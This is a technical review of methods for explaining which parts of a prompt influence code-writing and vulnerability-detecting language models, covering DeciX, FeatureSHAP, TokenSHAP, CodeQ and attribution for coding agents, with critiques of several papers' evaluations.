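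These are small models by current standards. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, a May 2026 comparison that promotes a specialised competitor, found that general models such as Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.7 classified 71% to 83% of samples correctly and wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe ones. That is clearly better than guessing, but accuracy can't show which evidence the models used. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by creating conditions known to bias human judgement. All the language models it evaluated were susceptible, often switching from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

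*Trusting the Tool* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It found that the language models it studied made almost no errors about local program structure, and concluded that their mistakes come from poor judgement rather than misreading the code. If so, low plausibility may become a less useful warning sign, because a faithful explanation of such a model could highlight exactly what an expert would, such as a bounds check and the copy it guards, even when the model's verdict is wrong.

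## How do these methods apply to language models that write code?

A vulnerability detector returns one probability, and the methods so far mostly measure how that number moves. A language model that writes code returns a program, one token at a time. Each token yᵢ depends on the prompt x and on the tokens already written, so the probability of the whole program is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

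A language model that writes code generates a sequence of tokens, so it has no single label to flip or decision boundary to cross. A different token near the start can change everything after it. If the model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce two different programs even when nothing is deleted. The prompt may also contain thousands of tokens of instructions, documentation and existing code.

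Suppose a prompt says "Return the numbers in descending order without duplicates", and the model writes this line of Python:

`return sorted(set(nums), reverse=True)`

One can delete "in descending order" from a prompt and run the model again to see whether the phrase affected the output. Expressing that output as a number is difficult.

### Two ways to score a change

One option is to keep the original program fixed and compute how probable it is under the changed prompt x′. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log probability over the m output tokens:

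S(x′) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The effect of the deletion is S(x) − S(x′). Random sampling doesn't affect this score, because the model generates nothing new.

Fixing the output can make the effect appear on an unexpected token, though. Without "in descending order", the natural answer is `return sorted(set(nums))`, so a closing bracket should follow `set(nums)`. Suppose deleting the phrase lowers the probability of a comma there from 0.95 to 0.05. Once the comma is in place, `reverse=True` is one of the few sensible continuations, so its probability may hardly change. An explanation of each output token would then link "in descending order" to the comma rather than to `reverse=True`.

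Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect. The line has 12 tokens if each word and symbol counts as one, so the average changes by ln(0.95/0.05)/12 ≈ 0.25. In a 200-token program, the same change would shift the average by 0.015. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) instead uses the log probability of the whole response, which changes by 2.9 in both cases.

The other option is to generate a new program and measure how similar it is to the old one. This works with closed models that return only text.

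| | Probability of the original output | Similarity of old and new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Text only |
| Random variation | None for a given output | Present if the model samples |
| Typical blind spot | What the model would have written instead | Changes in probability that leave the output the same |
| Typical false alarm | A less likely wording of the same program | A renamed variable or reordered lines |

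Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried both on summaries and on questions about text passages. Depending on the model and the task, some text-only measures gave explanations very close to those from log probabilities. This is encouraging for closed models, but similarity is harder to judge for code. If a prompt asks for a length check and deleting that request removes only `if (n <= 64)` from a long C function, the two programs are almost identical as text, but the one without the check has a buffer overflow.

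It may be better to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and count how often their results agree. Vitale and colleagues reject pass/fail tests because the two programs may both fail, which leaves nothing to compare. Comparing results avoids that problem, but it requires code that runs and a safe place to run it.

### Passing credit from one output token to the next

An early method for the comma problem comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeciX*. DeciX makes 500 copies of the prompt, replaces a random 20% of the tokens in each, and records which output tokens stay the same. For each output token, it fits a logistic model whose inputs are the presence of every prompt token and of the previous output token. It then passes the previous token's credit back to the prompt:

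new weight of prompt token j = direct weight + ω · (share of j in the previous output token's weights)

Here ω is the weight of the previous output token. Suppose "descending" and "numbers" have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 for the comma, and 0.1 each for the next token, `reverse`. The comma's weight for `reverse` is ω = 0.8. "Descending" has three-quarters of the two words' total weight for the comma, so its weight for `reverse` becomes 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.7. The weight of "numbers" becomes 0.3. The explanation of `reverse` now gives the most weight to "descending", which is the right word.

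DeciX compares outputs position by position. If a changed prompt makes the model write a comment first, all the later tokens shift and most count as changed, even if the code is the same.

Chen and colleagues tested DeciX on an API recommender, a Java-to-C# translator and a Python completion model. They replaced either the tokens each method selected or all the others, and counted how many output tokens stayed the same. DeciX beat LIME, LEMNA, SHAP and random selection on all three models. But Chen and colleagues gave the rival methods the tokens' arbitrary ID numbers as input. LIME normally uses on/off values that mark whether each token is present, which would have suited it better, so the comparison probably overstates DeciX's advantage.

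### FeatureSHAP

FeatureSHAP, the method that Vitale and colleagues propose, explains the whole output at once and divides the prompt into larger units, called features. It works as follows:

1. A splitter divides the input. For a written request, GPT-4.1-mini copies out segments such as the main task, a constraint or the required return value. For source code, a parser separates the function's declaration from each of its top-level statements.
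2. A modifier removes one or more features, and the model generates a new output.
3. A comparator scores the new output against the original from 0 to 1. For code it uses CodeBLEU, which combines overlapping text, syntax trees and data flow. For English summaries it uses BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context.
4. An estimator turns the similarities into Shapley values, normalised to add up to 1.

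In one example, the model summarises a Python function as creating a compute instance and waiting for the operation to finish. The declaration, `def create_instance(self, body, project_id=None):`, receives 45.53% of the credit, and the line that stores the operation's name receives 0%. The declaration's large share is plausible because the function's name states much of the summary. But removing the declaration also leaves indented lines outside any function, so part of that share may come from the model's response to broken code.

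The estimator comes from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which developed it for prompts in general. For each token, it subtracts the average similarity of outputs generated without the token from the average similarity of outputs generated with it. TokenSHAP always tries every prompt with one token missing, then adds a random sample of other combinations, whose size depends on a "sampling ratio".

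Vitale and colleagues set this ratio to 0, so FeatureSHAP removed only one feature at a time. If dᵢ is the drop in similarity after removing feature i, the estimate before normalisation is

φᵢ = dᵢ − (average drop for the other features)

This always ranks features in the same order as leave-one-out scoring, so it also fails to account for redundancy, such as when a prompt states a requirement in a sentence and again in an example. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), whose method selects passages for a language model to read, found leave-one-out scoring reasonable on a small budget but less accurate and robust than Shapley values.

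TokenSHAP's printed pseudocode takes the same shortcut as FeatureSHAP, because it limits the number of combinations to the number of tokens, which the single-token deletions already use up. The limit is probably a misprint, since Horovicz and Goldshmidt also report results with more combinations than it allows. They found that extra samples improved the estimates only once they covered about 40% of the possible combinations, which would mean some 420,000 queries for a 20-token prompt.

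### What the noise tests can show

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding an irrelevant feature to each prompt and measuring the importance score it received. In one test, the feature was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and in the other it came from a different prompt in the same dataset. They kept only the prompts for which the addition left the output exactly the same, so an accurate method should give the added feature a score near zero.

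The table gives the range of average scores across four models (GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder). In the last row, GPT-5-mini assigns the scores by reading the prompt and the output.

| Method | Nonsense, writing code | Nonsense, summarising code | Borrowed text, writing code | Borrowed text, summarising code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.017–0.049 | 0.009–0.025 | 0.017–0.035 |
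| TokenSHAP | 0.044–0.102 | 0.041–0.097 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.049–0.123 |
| Random scores | 0.161–0.180 | 0.173–0.194 | 0.146–0.170 | 0.163–0.190 |
| GPT-5-mini's judgement | – | – | 0.014–0.028 | 0.022–0.031 |

The test on which FeatureSHAP scores so well is circular when the sampling ratio is 0. The filter keeps a prompt only if the output is the same with and without the added feature. Leave-one-out scoring then removes that feature and compares the same two outputs, so the drop must be zero, apart from any variation between runs of the model. TokenSHAP doesn't have this advantage, because it removes one token of the added sentence at a time, and the filter doesn't ensure that the remaining fragment leaves the output unchanged.

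The sampling ratio that Vitale and colleagues report and the number of queries in their cost experiment both suggest that the noise tests deleted one feature at a time. But the tests may have used more combinations. The study excluded prompts with more than 12 features so that exact Shapley values would be feasible, and leave-one-out scoring doesn't need that limit.

GPT-5-mini's results are another reason for caution. It scored about as well as FeatureSHAP without running the model it was explaining. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini can spot the added text because the text doesn't fit. A method can therefore pass this test without any information about what influenced the model. The researchers did not test the effect of deleting the highest-scoring features, so the claim of higher fidelity is based only on irrelevant features.

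About 990 of the 1,140 code-writing prompts had few enough features to qualify for the filter. Adding nonsense left the output identical for only 127 to 395 of them, depending on the model, and changed it for the other 60% to 87%. Many of those changes may be trivial, but they mean that removing almost any part of a prompt can lower the similarity a little. A sensible precaution is to measure the typical drop for irrelevant text first, and to treat a requirement as influential only if its drop is clearly larger.

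### What larger units save, and what they hide

The reduction in cost is much better established. Vitale and colleagues ran FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP on 400 inputs for each task.

| | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts, writing code | about 7 | about 142 |
| Changed prompts, summarising code | about 5 | more than 120 |
| Time with GPT-4.1-nano, writing code | about 15 s | about 51 s |
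| Cost with GPT-4.1-nano, writing code | about $0.002 | about $0.015 |
| Cost with GPT-4.1-nano, summarising code | under $0.0002 | about $0.005 |

For code generation, the number of queries fell by a factor of 20, but the time fell by a factor of only 3.4. Splitting the prompt and computing CodeBLEU probably account for much of the remaining time.

Exact Shapley values are practical with so few features. Eight features have 256 combinations, and querying them all would also give every interaction between the features. At about two seconds per query, this would take under ten minutes. Computing exact values seems a better use of larger units than stopping at leave-one-out scores, at least when the explanation is worth the wait.

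Larger units are also easier to read. In a survey, 37 people rated six FeatureSHAP explanations, giving them a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The participants all came from the researchers' academic network, and included 18 doctoral students and seven people who worked in industry. To rate faithfulness, participants were asked whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output, so even those ratings measure plausibility. The survey also didn't compare the explanations with random highlights or with no highlights. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the others.

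The explanation can't distinguish between the parts of a unit. If a model summarises a C function containing `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);`, a splitter that works by top-level statement treats the whole line as one feature, so the explanation can't show whether the check or the copy mattered. The same splitter would also treat a fifty-line loop as a single feature.

The scores also depend on where the prompt is split. When GPT-4.1-mini split each prompt ten times, the most common split appeared in 86% of runs on average, but in only 20% of runs for the least stable prompt. Its splits were closer to a human's than splits at full stops were, though only one person made the reference splits.

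As a compromise, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score large units first and then divide only the important ones. For a 3,000-token prompt with 20 sections of 15 lines and ten tokens to a line, scoring the sections takes 20 queries, scoring the lines of the top two sections takes 30, and scoring the tokens of the top three lines takes another 30. Including one query for the original prompt, the total is 81 queries, compared with 3,001 for scoring every token. However, a section that repeats information found elsewhere may score zero in the first round and never be divided.

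### CodeQ: from thousands of local explanations to a global one

CodeQ goes in the other direction. It starts with single tokens and groups them afterwards. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, look for a small set of earlier tokens, called a rationale, that is sufficient for the model to predict each generated token:

1. Start with no context.
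2. Try adding each available token and compute the probability of the generated token.
3. Keep the addition that raises this probability most.
4. Repeat until the selected tokens are enough to preserve the prediction.

In their example, the rationale for `else` contains "Python", `if`, "If", a line break, `self`, `context` and `=`.

Starting from an empty input and adding code has the opposite weakness to deleting code from the full input. With the "both" detector, neither call raises the output alone, so the method has no basis for choosing which to add first. With the "either" detector, the method reports only one call, as delta debugging does.

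The model must also work with these tiny contexts, so Khati and colleagues fine-tuned codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model for Python, on inputs with missing tokens. The need for fine-tuning rules out closed models, and the explanations describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

They say the search needs far fewer queries than Kernel SHAP, which they estimate needs 3,048 for a 500-token context. But adding seven tokens one by one to explain a single output token takes 500 + 499 + … + 494 = 3,479 queries. At this context length, the search needs fewer queries than Kernel SHAP only for rationales of six tokens or fewer.

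CodeQ next uses the syntax tree to assign each token to a category, such as loops or punctuation, and adds up the results over many programs. Khati and colleagues did this for 12,000 sequences generated from 400 prompts. The table shows selected categories for prompts containing a function signature and part of its body.

| Category of the supporting token | Average appearances in rationales | Median probability |
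|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

They conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax much more than on program logic. The paper's text and table give different totals, but loops are rare in both. However, any Python function has many more names and punctuation marks than `for` keywords, so even randomly chosen rationales would show this pattern. Testing the conclusion would require dividing each count by how often its category appears in the prompts. If anything, the table's last column suggests the opposite, because loops and exceptions have higher probabilities when they do appear.

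Grouping tokens also cut the entropy of the results, a measure of their unpredictability, by 46% to 52%. Khati and colleagues treat this as evidence that the categories capture real structure. But merging outcomes can never raise entropy, and sorting tokens into arbitrary groups would lower it too. Testing their claim would require comparing the categories with random groups of the same sizes.

In a separate study, also with 37 people, participants marked the tokens they thought responsible for selected outputs. The Jaccard similarity between their choices and CodeQ's was only 0.074 for Python completions, about what two lists of seven tokens have if they share one. For Java tests written by another model, it was 0.306. Low agreement is unsurprising because eight of the ten examples contained errors, so participants often had to guess why a model had made a mistake.

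Combining local explanations from many examples is still a good idea because it could show that a model regularly ignores one kind of requirement, which no single explanation can establish. But the combined result will also contain any systematic error in the local explanations, and more examples won't remove it.

### Long contexts and coding agents

Researchers working on long contexts are now trying to approximate leave-one-out scores with fewer model calls. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate all the scores at once if the model's behaviour is stable enough. It also lists shortcuts from earlier work, such as reusing stored computation, scoring in stages and replacing the model with one that uses less compute.

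When a language model writes code, a low score for part of the prompt can also mean that the model learned the answer in training. If a prompt asks for a standard sorting algorithm and describes it in detail, deleting the description may not change the output. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests a rule for such cases. With k passages, a passage counts as support if it has at least 1/k of the total positive leave-one-out score, and if no passage qualifies, the rule credits the model's own knowledge. But at least one passage qualifies whenever any score is positive, because the largest of k shares can't be below 1/k. The rule would therefore also need a minimum effect size.

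Coding agents are harder to explain because they read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Deleting one instruction can change which file an agent opens next, and therefore everything it reads afterward. Very little published work seems to attribute an agent's actions to particular parts of its context.

The experiments closest to these methods remove whole instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) ran agents with and without the files that tell them how to work in a repository. With the files, agents ran more tests, explored more and used more of the repository's own tools, but the overviews in the files did not help them reach the relevant code effectively. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) made a similar comparison with Claude Code and Codex. It put the file in the system prompt for one agent and in the user's message for the other, so a difference between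 the agents could be due to placement. Both papers' results are averages over many tasks, so they don't show which line of a file led to which action.

The same approach could work for sections of a file, but it would be expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* capped each Claude Code run at $6. At that limit, deleting 20 sections one at a time, plus one run with the full file, would cost up to $126 for a single task, or $630 with five repeats of each run to average out randomness. Another option is to keep the agent's recorded steps fixed and measure how each deletion changes the probability of its final edit. That would cost far less, but it requires token probabilities and leaves out an instruction's effect on what the agent read.
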